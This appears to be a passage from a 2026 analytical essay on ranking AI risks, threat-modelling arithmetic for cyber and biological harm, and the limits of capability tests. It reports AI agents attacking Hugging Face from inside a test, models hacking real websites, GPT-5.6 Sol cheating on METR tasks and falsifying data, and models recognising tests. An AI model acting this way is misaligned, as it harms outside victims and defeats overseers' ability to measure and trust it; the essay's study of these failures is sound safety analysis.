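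The evidence on unemployment is much weaker. In the spring of 2026 the US rate was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate, according to figures Narayanan and Kapoor take from Thompson. These figures show no sign of mass unemployment, though a national average can hide heavy losses in a few occupations.

Other critics object to who sets the priorities. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, contrast AI with nuclear power and weapons, for which Cold War risk analyses established how much danger society would accept. No comparable agreement exists for AI. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations have set levels of acceptable risk themselves, without democratic debate, and that a supposed arms race and "speculative" threats to human existence have skewed those levels. Sinha (2026),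 in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that talk of superintelligent machines escaping human control misdirects public concern.

These criticisms are fair about who has had the most influence, but two developments in 2026 weaken them. The Five Eyes agencies, which don't sell AI models, issued their own warning about cyberattacks, although security agencies are no substitute for public debate. The Hugging Face incident, which Sinha counts among the triggers of the latest alarm, was an actual break-in with a victim. Present harms are also harder to separate from feared ones than the critics imply. One respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, listed AI-enabled cyberweapons among AI's "immediate and tangible" effects.

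Narayanan and Kapoor's case for giving misalignment a lower priority depends on their definition of a speculative risk. They call a risk speculative if its true probability may be zero and research could find out whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers estimated that an asteroid called YR4 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. Catastrophic misalignment also meets the definition, but nuclear war does not, because no measurement today could reveal whether one will happen.

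But a risk that might be zero can still deserve urgent attention. When astronomers think an asteroid might hit the Earth, they take more measurements, because waiting for the impact would be reckless. The incidents of 2026 also count against another part of the argument, Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that a badly behaved system would fail in less important settings, and that its owners would shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusted it with serious decisions. OpenAI did shut down its research model, but only after the agents had attacked another company from inside a test, and testing can't safely filter out dangerous systems if they can do damage during the test.

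The best reason to keep catastrophic risks near the top is that society may not get a chance to learn from the first catastrophe. People can see and measure fraud and discrimination and improve the law, however slowly. An engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone corrected the mistake that allowed it. Concentrated power is the main exception among the ordinary harms, because those who hold it can block the reforms that would take it away, so it is the ordinary harm that most deserves a place on the list. The autonomy category already covers part of it, since that category includes the effect of automated research on the balance of power.

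Adding concentrated power to the list would change policy, because some protections against it conflict with protections against the other risks. If a government licenses powerful models and restricts open-weight ones, fewer criminals may get them, but a handful of companies and officials gain more control over AI. Letting everyone download the models spreads power more widely, along with the tools for attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access, though they admit it would be dangerous if AI proved uncontrollable. Anyone who ranks only cyber, biological and autonomy risks will tend to underestimate the dangers of central control.

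### Whether the three categories are separate

Rescorla's advice on AI agents raises a different problem for ranking the risks. An agent might do damage because its provider is malicious, it makes a mistake, it follows a badly worded instruction, or an outsider has hidden instructions in something it reads. Rescorla recommends treating the model as "maximally malicious" whatever the cause. The possible damage then depends mainly on what the agent is able and allowed to do. A model that is good at breaking into computers can do so for a criminal or to get around an obstacle in its own task, and limits on its access help in both cases.

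A ranking can count the same danger twice. In an invented example, a panel puts next year's chance of a serious incident at 6% for cyber, 5% for biology and 4% for autonomy. The cyber and autonomy figures each include 2 percentage points for the same possible event, in which agents escape from a test and attack an outside company. Adding the three figures gives 15%, but the chance of at least one serious incident is at most 13%. If the panel counts the shared event only under autonomy, cyber falls to 4% and biology takes first place, although the danger hasn't changed.

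Biological and autonomy risks overlap too. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) observes that extreme scenarios of AI taking control often involve engineered pathogens. Monitoring the equipment needed to make these pathogens would therefore offer some protection against both terrorists and rogue models.

The Hugging Face incident supports the objection. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that cyber tests and expert assessments had led the research group Epoch AI to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. Tests designed to measure cyber risk had therefore given useful information about autonomy risk. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, say that the AI safety community has largely treated such incidents as a crisis for alignment, and present their view as a middle ground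 between that community and cybersecurity experts.

But hacking skill explains only what the agents could do, not why they tried. The instructions and software that OpenAI gives to customers could make such attacks far rarer without making the models any worse at hacking, so the propensity to attack must have a partly separate cause and needs its own remedies. Conversely, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes biological misuse as a harm that AI can enable without being misaligned.

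Following Rescorla's advice would also make agents less useful, as Rescorla acknowledges, because every restriction limits what they can do for people. A company that wants agents to do its AI research has to give them computers, data and permission to run experiments. As it relies on them more, it can depend less on access limits alone, and the agents' propensities matter more.

The overlap is a good reason to compare safeguards as well as categories. A planner could count each possible incident once, then estimate how much of the total harm each safeguard would prevent. Better isolation of test environments would get credit for preventing both database theft and runaway agents. The planner would still have to choose between safeguards, because DNA screening can't stop an agent from breaking into a server.

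## How threat models turn a capability into an estimate of risk

To estimate how much harm a safeguard would prevent, a planner needs an account of how the harm would happen. A threat model lists everything that has to go right for a particular attacker. An AI model's test score usually bears on only one or two items on the list, and analysts estimate the rest from crime statistics, history and expert guesses.

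### From a list of steps to a number

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the risk from gangs that steal data. The analyst names the actor (a gang with moderate skill and little money) and the harmful outcome (the theft and sale of a company's customer records). To cause that outcome, the gang must complete five steps: choose a target, find a weakness, get in, reach the records unnoticed, and sell them. The analyst estimates the gang's chance of success at each step and looks for the bottleneck, the step that stops most attempts. The analyst then estimates how much an AI model would improve each chance. Multiplying the five chances gives the chance that a whole attempt succeeds.

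| Step | No AI model | AI helps find weaknesses | AI helps choose targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Find a weakness | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Get in | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reach the records unnoticed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sell the records | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Whole attempt | 1.8% | 7.2% | 2.25% |

Help with the bottleneck makes the gang four times as likely to succeed. Perfect help with choosing targets makes success only 25% more likely, because the gang was already good at that. A model could therefore score perfectly on a test of target selection and add little to the risk.

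The remaining parts of the calculation are the number of attempts and the harm from each success. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, combine them in the usual way:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

If the gang makes 1,000 attempts a year and each success costs the victim $2 million, the expected harm is $36 million a year without AI and $144 million with AI help at the bottleneck. If the AI also saves the gang enough time to make 2,000 attempts, the expected harm doubles to $288 million. A test that measured only the success rate would miss the increase from the extra attempts.

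Defenders can use the same arithmetic. Halving the chance of success at any one step halves the overall chance, so they can choose whichever step takes the least effort to make harder, even if it isn't the bottleneck.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a much shorter version of the method, which multiplies three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. A short formula is easier to fill in, but this one includes the bottleneck in the last term instead of estimating it separately.

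The ladders and gates that CSIS uses are a picture of the same method, with the theft as the gate and the gang's skill, money and access as the ladder. CSIS wants every test of a dangerous capability to come with six pieces of information:

- the harmful outcome
- the actor and what it already has
- the bottleneck that the AI weakens
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
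- the human help and physical constraints that remain
- whether the same capability also helps defenders

Listing the capabilities an actor needs to cause a given harm is most useful for comparing actors. A state laboratory may lack only one of them, so an AI model that supplies it makes the harm possible, while a novice who gets the same help may still be far from able to cause the harm. But the list contains no numbers, and two analysts who agree on it could still give estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of a hundred.

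### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives the right answer only if each chance applies to attackers who have completed all the earlier steps. Such figures are hard to get, and analysts often have only an average for each step. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation ignores correlations between steps.

The error can be large. Suppose half the gangs in the example are skilled. A skilled gang has a 0.9 chance of getting in and a 0.9 chance of then reaching the records, while an unskilled gang has a 0.1 chance at each step. The average for each step is still 0.5, as in the table. But most of the gangs that get in are skilled and will probably reach the records too, so 41% of gangs complete both steps (half of 0.9² plus half of 0.1²), not 25%. If skill makes no difference to the other steps, the whole attack succeeds about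 3.0% of the time instead of 1.8%.

Retries can matter even more. If a gang can make ten independent attempts to find a weakness, each with a 0.1 chance of success, it has a 65% chance of finding at least one, and its overall chance rises from 1.8% to 11.7%. Retries don't help if the 0.1 means that one gang in ten knows how to find the weakness and the other nine never will. AI agents can repeat a failed search thousands of times overnight, so a cyber threat model that allows one try per step will probably underestimate the risk. In a laboratory, each new try takes time and materials. In either case, a failed attempt may also alert somebody, which lowers the next one's chance of success.

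Attackers may also have more than one route. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, distinguish three cases, which they label AND, OR and CHOICE. Suppose a gang has a 0.3 chance of getting in by deceiving an employee and a 0.2 chance of getting in through a software flaw. If it needs both to work (AND), its chance is 0.06. If it can try both and needs only one to work (OR), its chance is 0.44. If it has time to try only one (CHOICE), its chance is at most 0.3.

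Murray and colleagues also point out that an attacker who has found a way to move between machines may reuse it, so the same step gets easier later in the attack. They still assume, as a first approximation, that an attacker must succeed at every main step. Without this assumption, they would have to ask experts for far more estimates, many of which would be little better than guesses.

### Cyber threat models

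AI companies' cyber threat models mostly don't produce a numerical estimate of risk. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, build theirs. They usually start by identifying the worst outcomes, partly by studying past disasters such as the NotPetya malware, and then look for the stages at which an attacker would need an AI model's help. Their policies have converged on two scenarios, one in which a model lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and one in which a model carries out a whole attack by itself.

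The two scenarios change different parts of the formula. Help for novices mainly increases the number of attackers and their chance of success. Full automation also removes the limit on the number of attempts, because an AI system, unlike a human team, can work against many targets without rest.

The Forum admits to some gaps. Company policies generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups, which could do the most harm. Several thresholds also require "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, which leaves each developer to judge how much that is. Companies have not settled whether to count small amounts of help spread over many novices. Under the formula, such help should count, since 10,000 novices who each cause $100,000 of damage do as much harm as one group that causes $1 billion.

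Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, are more critical. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), they found that many company thresholds rely on test scores or narrow scenarios and have only weak links to evidence. They propose using Bayesian networks instead. In these diagrams, each box is an uncertain quantity, and arrows show which quantities influence which. Each box has probabilities that depend on the boxes pointing to it.

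In the gang example, a box for skill would have arrows to "gets in" and "reaches the records", so the calculation would account for the correlation. New evidence can also change the network's probabilities. If a gang gets in, the probability that it is skilled rises from 50% to 90%. Jackson and colleagues apply the idea to phishing, in which fraudulent messages are used to trick people into giving up money or passwords, and break it down into quantities that researchers could measure. They show how one might set a limit but deliberately don't propose a single threshold.

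Threat models go out of date when their assumptions about attackers stop being true. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, with demands of up to $500,000. Analysts used to assume that unskilled attackers would carry out simple attacks, so a threat model from that time would have listed the wrong steps for this criminal.

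Murray and colleagues, a team led by the non-profit SaferAI, have done some of the most detailed public quantitative work. They built nine threat models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success, and the damage in dollars. They first made these estimates for a world without useful AI, using crime data and past cases. They then estimated how each figure would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks came from two public tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

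Nine security experts took part in a Delphi study, in which they gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again, but only for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used AI models playing the part of experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. The researchers then used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws many random combinations from the ranges of all the estimates, to show how uncertain the total was.

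In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of 2025 increased the expected damage. The increase came from more attackers, more attempts, higher chances of success and more damage per attack. AI didn't consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. This is a weak reason to doubt policies that consider only novices, because most of the estimates came from AI models. In the one scenario that allowed a comparison, the AI models' estimates showed a smaller increase in risk than the human experts' estimates did, and less uncertainty. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success.

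Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They think the main benefit is that experts can see which estimate they disagree about. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a later post about the project, says that the project's reliance on only two tests is probably its main limitation. Some of the experts thought the hacking task they were shown had little to do with the step they had to estimate.

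Anterola and colleagues used newer evidence, including Mythos Preview's results on AISI's cyber range The Last Ones. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, so the choice of starting point alone can change the final estimate thirtyfold.

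They then estimate how far a developer would have to restrict access to a model like Mythos Preview to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. Their central estimate is that attackers' effective access would have to fall to about 1.5% of what a public service would allow, which implies that fully public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year.

That figure is only an illustration. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves, and success on a cyber range without defenders poorly predicts success against real companies. Californian law also applies the $1 billion limit to a single incident, not a year's total. However, even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the same calculation gives about $13 billion of added harm. If the other inputs are roughly right, the conclusion that public access would exceed the limit is therefore more secure than the estimate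 of how much it would exceed it by.

They propose a simpler test for the threshold that does not depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the whole range at a rate clearly above zero, with the number of attempts and the computing budget fixed in advance. Fixing the number of attempts matters because GPT-5.5's two successes in ten attempts in an earlier test are compatible with a true success rate between 3% and 56%.

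### A biological threat model

Righetti (2025) applies the method to a single biological scenario in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. In this scenario, one person or a group of up to five, acting without support from a state or terrorist organisation, starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

Righetti divides the people who might attempt an attack with a virus into biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. The calculation has six inputs: how many people are in each group, what share could make a virus in a laboratory, what share the authorities would catch or stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. Righetti based the estimates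 on past attacks, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

In the main scenario, an AI model crosses two thresholds. It enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and it helps people write attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave their own estimates.

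| Estimate | Without AI help | With AI past both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| People who could engineer a virus (Righetti) | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack (Righetti) | 0.15% (range 0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (range 0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack (reviewers) | 0.1% (range 0.01–1%) | 0.6% (range 0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year (Righetti) | 2,000 | 14,000 |
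| Expected deaths per year (reviewers) | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people are not specialists, and Righetti assumes that they are less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with doctorates. A count of the people an AI model could help would therefore overstate the increase in risk.

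The experts Righetti interviewed thought that no single barrier blocks every attack. Many compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where an attack gets through only if the holes line up. Removing two defences can raise the risk by much more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. In the gang example, raising the chance of finding a weakness to 0.4 multiplies the total by four, and raising the chance of getting in to 1.0 doubles it, so doing both multiplies it by eight. In Righetti's calculation, an AI model that also helped people identify dangerous new viruses could raise the expected deaths to 50,000 a year.

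The sevenfold increase is more reliable than either of the percentages behind it. Righetti assumes that AI does not change an attack's chance of becoming an epidemic, so an error in that estimate changes both percentages by the same factor and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Errors like this do change the absolute risk. If the true share of people who would attempt an attack is a tenth of Righetti's estimate, the risk is also a tenth as large, and no laboratory trial would reveal the mistake. The reviewers' similar answers are only modest support, because they were reviewing Righetti's work and may have stayed close to its numbers.

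The trial with 153 novices found no clear benefit from the models of mid-2025. Righetti's estimates describe what would follow if a future trial did find one, so they don't show whether AI models have crossed the thresholds. The estimates leave out state programmes, larger groups and agents such as anthrax, so Righetti suggests treating them as a lower bound on biological risk from AI models that reach the thresholds.

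Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a biological threshold with the method they used for cyber risk, but concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number. This is consistent with Righetti, because the two uses require different precision. A regulator who wants to enforce a limit needs a figure that will withstand an audit, while someone deciding how much to spend on prevention can use a range as wide as 0.15% to 13%, as long as the uncertainty is clearly stated.

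### Misaligned action has no attacker to count

Cyber and biological threat models both begin with people who want to do harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, points out that the term "threat modelling" implies such a person, but that some AI risks don't involve one. Chin prefers to describe a pathway from a hazard, such as a dangerous capability, to an event and then to its consequences.

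When the threat is misaligned action by the model itself, an analyst cannot count potential attackers or estimate how many will try this year. The model's propensity to act harmfully takes the place of human intent. Detection also matters more, because the developer runs the model on its own systems and can watch what it does. A threat model built around malicious customers would also miss some important systems. Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment covers an internal model, Model 2, that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. According to Axios, the company does not plan to release it, so no customer will be able to misuse it, but it could still do damage inside Anthropic.

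Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) was an earlier step towards this form. It combined evidence about a model's capabilities and propensities with alignment audits and monitoring, and argued that this evidence was strongly reassuring about any harm that would require the model to work reliably for a long time while evading detection. A model with a 99% chance of escaping notice each time it acts has only a 37% chance of escaping notice through 100 independent actions. But the evidence becomes less reassuring as models get more reliable at long tasks.

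The August 2026 assessment is more formal. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), goes through it claim by claim. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, among them sabotage of safety research, hidden faults in the code or training data of future models, escape to outside computers, and interference with other AI developers or governments. It then divides misalignment into three types. Known misalignment is what the company has reason to think its models already have. Unknown pervasive misalignment would be severe and appear across a broad range of situations. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would be severe but appear only in narrow circumstances that tests might miss. For each type, the calculation is:

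risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic rates the risks in words such as "low", but invented numbers can show how the formula works. If known misalignment were certain to occur and would do 1 unit of harm, and safeguards stopped 90% of that harm, the risk would be 0.1. If unknown pervasive misalignment had only a 1% probability but would do 1,000 units of harm, and safeguards stopped half of it, the risk would be 5, or fifty times as much. Most of the total comes from the type of misalignment that nobody has observed, so the result depends heavily on how well Anthropic could detect it.

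Anthropic's argument therefore depends on its claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving evidence. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A model that was good at hiding would make misalignment look less likely than it was and would also defeat more of the safeguards. If the true figures in the example were 3% and 90% instead of 1% and 50%, the risk would be 27, more than five times the estimate. Like the gangs' skill, the model's ability to hide affects two terms, so treating those terms as independent gives too low an estimate.

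Mowshowitz agrees that models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now, but doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. In one of the company's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review prompted by the events at OpenAI. This is good evidence that the safeguards could miss a larger fraction of harm than Anthropic thinks, although its monitoring of ordinary internal work may be better than its monitoring of tests. Mowshowitz also rejects the claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, because a company that has not noticed a fault is unlikely to have guarded against it.

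The list of eight pathways has a similar weakness. A company that prepares for eight named failures should handle those well, but that is weak evidence that it would handle a ninth. According to Mowshowitz, the August threat model concentrates on intentional harm and leaves out honest mistakes. Much of the damage at OpenAI in July was a by-product of agents trying to pass a test, so a threat model based on deliberate sabotage describes it poorly.

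Automated AI research is even harder to describe as a series of steps, since it could worsen many dangers without leading to any particular disaster. Anterola and colleagues measure the rate of AI progress and check whether a new model breaks from the earlier trend, instead of estimating the harm. Outsiders can audit such a threshold more easily than an estimate of harm. But crossing it shows only that research has sped up, and an analyst still has to decide how dangerous that is.

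### How company policies scored

Few AI companies' safety policies state what would have to go wrong and how likely it is. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) graded the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The median for risk identification, which includes risk modelling, was 16%. A policy that matched the best company on every risk identification criterion would have scored 47% on that part.

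The assessment was done by researchers at SaferAI, which promotes the method they used to score the companies. The scores also measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. But a company that adopted all the best existing practices would have scored almost three times the median for risk identification, so an impossible standard can't fully explain the low scores.

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, the same gap that Mowshowitz sees in Anthropic's eight pathways. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many policies use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. If one of these companies calculated that its new model would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1%, it probably couldn't tell from its policy whether that was too much.

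## Whether test results can be compared across the three risks

Even if a policy set a precise limit, applying it would require test results, and the tests for cyber, biological and autonomy risk measure very different things.

Cyber tests usually require a model to carry out an attack. In ExploitGym, a model succeeds only if it breaks into the target machine and retrieves a secret string, though the targets may be easier than real ones.

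Biology tests mostly consist of questions about laboratory work. OpenAI uses 322 virology problems written by specialists, each describing an experiment and listing several statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Experts averaged 22% and GPT-6 Astra scored 56%. A correct answer is a proxy for what a person would do next in the laboratory, and the trial with 153 novices showed how uncertain it is to infer one from the other.

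Autonomy needs tests of both ability and tendency. To measure ability, OpenAI gives models 41 real faults from its own research experiments, which took its researchers hours or days to fix. To measure tendency, testers tempt a model to misbehave and see whether it does. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a "honeypot" test, in which a model given a very hard hacking task can cheat by attacking a system outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none, though OpenAI elsewhere reports 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same test.

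### Why equal scores do not mean equal danger

Three of Astra's results from September 2026 show that a percentage means little by itself. The ExploitGym score comes from the programmer Simon Willison, and the rest come from OpenAI's system card.

| Test | Astra's score | What the score counts | OpenAI's rating for that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 42% | Working attacks that use known flaws | Critical |
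| Virology problems | 56% | Correct answers about experiments | High |
| Research faults | 78% | Faults found in OpenAI's experiments | Below High |

The lowest score, 42% on ExploitGym, goes with the highest rating, OpenAI's "Critical". That score represents about 370 working attacks, while the 56% on the virology test represents about 180 correct answers, which cannot themselves infect anyone. For autonomy, finding a fault in an experiment is ordinary, useful work that becomes dangerous only if research starts to move faster than people can supervise it. The "Critical" rating also depended less on ExploitGym than on Astra's attacks on a hardened browser and operating system.

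OpenAI's ratings can't be compared directly either. "High" in biology means a model could give a novice meaningful help with a known threat. "High" in cyber means it could remove a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating operations against reasonably well-protected targets. A model rated High in both has met two different criteria, and the ratings don't show which capability would hurt more people.

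Pass marks differ too. OpenAI bases the pass marks for its four tests of practical biology on the performance of human experts. Three are roughly the score that only one expert in five would beat, and the fourth is the score earned by giving the experts' most common answer to each question. Astra passed three of the four tests, which is good evidence of knowledge but not of uplift.

### Saturation

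OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on 63 hacking challenges that the company had picked because an earlier model rarely solved them. By September OpenAI had retired the test because it was saturated.

Scores can also stop being informative well below 100%. OpenAI's 60-question biology test covers practical knowledge that biologists pick up in the laboratory. The best GPT-5.6 model scored 84.1% after an adjustment for refusals, slightly less than the older GPT-5.5, and OpenAI suspected that the difference was noise. With only 60 questions, chance could easily move a score of 84% by nine percentage points in either direction, so the test can no longer show whether a new model is better than the last one.

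Autonomy tests have the same problem. In January, METR (2026) went from 14 to 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but even those soon became too easy to measure the strongest models' abilities.

Cyber tests are the easiest to replace. When models master one, testers can move on to a harder target, because researchers keep finding new flaws in real software, and see whether the attack works. Biology testers need experimental results that models haven't already seen, and even a precise score on a new test may leave them unsure how dangerous the model is. OpenAI obtained unpublished data from outside scientists for three new tests of advanced biological design, such as predicting how changes to a protein affect what it does. To decide what scores would be alarming, it surveyed 14 outside experts and set preliminary pass marks, but acknowledged that this was difficult.

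### Computing budgets and tools

Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. The tools a model is given can make a very large difference, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. This test measures how well models find their way through unfamiliar environments, not whether they have dangerous skills. According to Willison, Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software, at a cost of $26,000. With OpenAI's own software, which let the model keep its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. A tester who used only the standard software would have missed more than a third of the score the model could reach.

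Cyber results shift in a similar way. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of the 197 challenges it attempted in Irregular's main test (10%), but in the September comparison with Astra it solved 15%. The set of challenges had changed, and the tools may have changed too. Astra solved 38%, which is two and a half times Sol's September rate but four times its July rate. Comparing figures from different reports can therefore make a change in the test look like progress.

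A larger computing budget probably helps more in cyber than in biology. A model can run an attack, change the code if it fails and try again. It can also reason for longer about a virology question, but it can't run the experiment to check its answer. More tokens would correct some of the underestimate in AISI's time horizons, but a written biology test would still not measure laboratory success, however many tokens the model used.

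Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Irregular found that Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The nine solved scenarios are more relevant to an attacker who can fail unnoticed, and the 59% rate to one who will probably get only one chance.

### Refusals that hide ability

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal in a test normally counts as a wrong answer. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63.3% on the 60 questions about practical biology, below the pass mark of 80%. If every refusal counts as a correct answer, the score is 90%. The same adjustment raises the score of GPT-5.4, an earlier model, from 65% to 83.8%.

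Astra's percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 mistakes. In its own tests, SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%. The right figure depends on how the model would have answered the refused questions, which nobody knows. OpenAI's adjustment is deliberately cautious, because the model would probably have got some of the 16 wrong.

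Testers can keep refusals from lowering scores by using a "helpful-only" version of a model, which the developer has not trained to refuse. But that version doesn't always score higher. On one of OpenAI's new protein tests, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40, so training a model differently may change more than its willingness to answer.

Refusals can hide even more of a model's ability in cyber tests. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives approved defenders a less restricted service. When OpenAI asked Astra to demonstrate that software flaws could be exploited, the model completed 2.4% of the requests under the ordinary restrictions and 92% under Daybreak Blue. An outside tester with an ordinary account would have concluded that the model was nearly useless for this work. But the lower figure better reflects what a typical customer can get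 from the model, so a report on misuse should give both.

### Tasks with no valid solution

A test can make a model look weaker than it is if some of its problems are impossible to solve. In July, OpenAI replaced OPQA, a test of AI research skills, partly because a review had found problems that nobody could solve under the test's conditions. If the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model has solved are all impossible, the highest possible score on the version involved in the Hugging Face incident would be 78%, and a model that scored 70% would be much closer to the limit than it seemed.

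Faulty tests can also give answers away. In one OpenAI biology test, models had to work out which of five proteins would attach to a target. Only one was ever correct, but OpenAI didn't tell the models this. Some early versions of its models worked it out from a label in the test's software that contained "single_true". Astra scored 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, although someone who knew there was one right answer could have got about 20% by guessing. These scores reflect something besides knowledge of proteins, and OpenAI has retired the test.

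### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

Impossible tasks also encourage cheating, which caused the most serious measurement failure of 2026. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, Sol hid an attack in a draft submission to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

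METR normally counts an attempt that involves cheating as a failure. It also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every 4.2 months, the rate AISI calculated from METR's earlier data, a gap that large equals about 19 months of progress. The way cheating is counted also affects how Sol compares with other models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the usual method puts Sol about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. Counting cheating as success would put it far ahead of both.

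None of the three ways to score a cheating attempt is satisfactory. Counting it as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out all such attempts removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle estimate has an upper limit of more than a year of continuous work.

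METR called none of the figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond other leading models on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a reasonable judgement, but it uses the trend to assess the model, when the time horizon was supposed to show whether the model fitted the trend. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

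Testers for different risks can score the same act differently. When Sol broke into the grading system, it failed a software task under METR's usual rule. A cyber tester could count the break-in as a successful attack, and an alignment tester could count it as a dangerous tendency. A low autonomy score may therefore hide evidence that a model is more dangerous.

METR found the visible cheating reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If later models appear to cheat much less, METR might become more worried, since the models could have got better at avoiding detection.

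### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked in Astra's written reasoning for signs that it recognised tests, since it might then behave better than usual. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, this rose to 51% for Astra.

Apollo also gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless told OpenAI that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra recognised tests so often and Apollo had only three days to examine it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that signs of test recognition were even more common in the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

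OpenAI has tried to make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to AI agents, replayed each one up to the last step, and let Astra and Sol finish it with simulated tools. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of runs and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so recognising the test probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. This check doesn't account for runs in which a model noticed the test without mentioning it.

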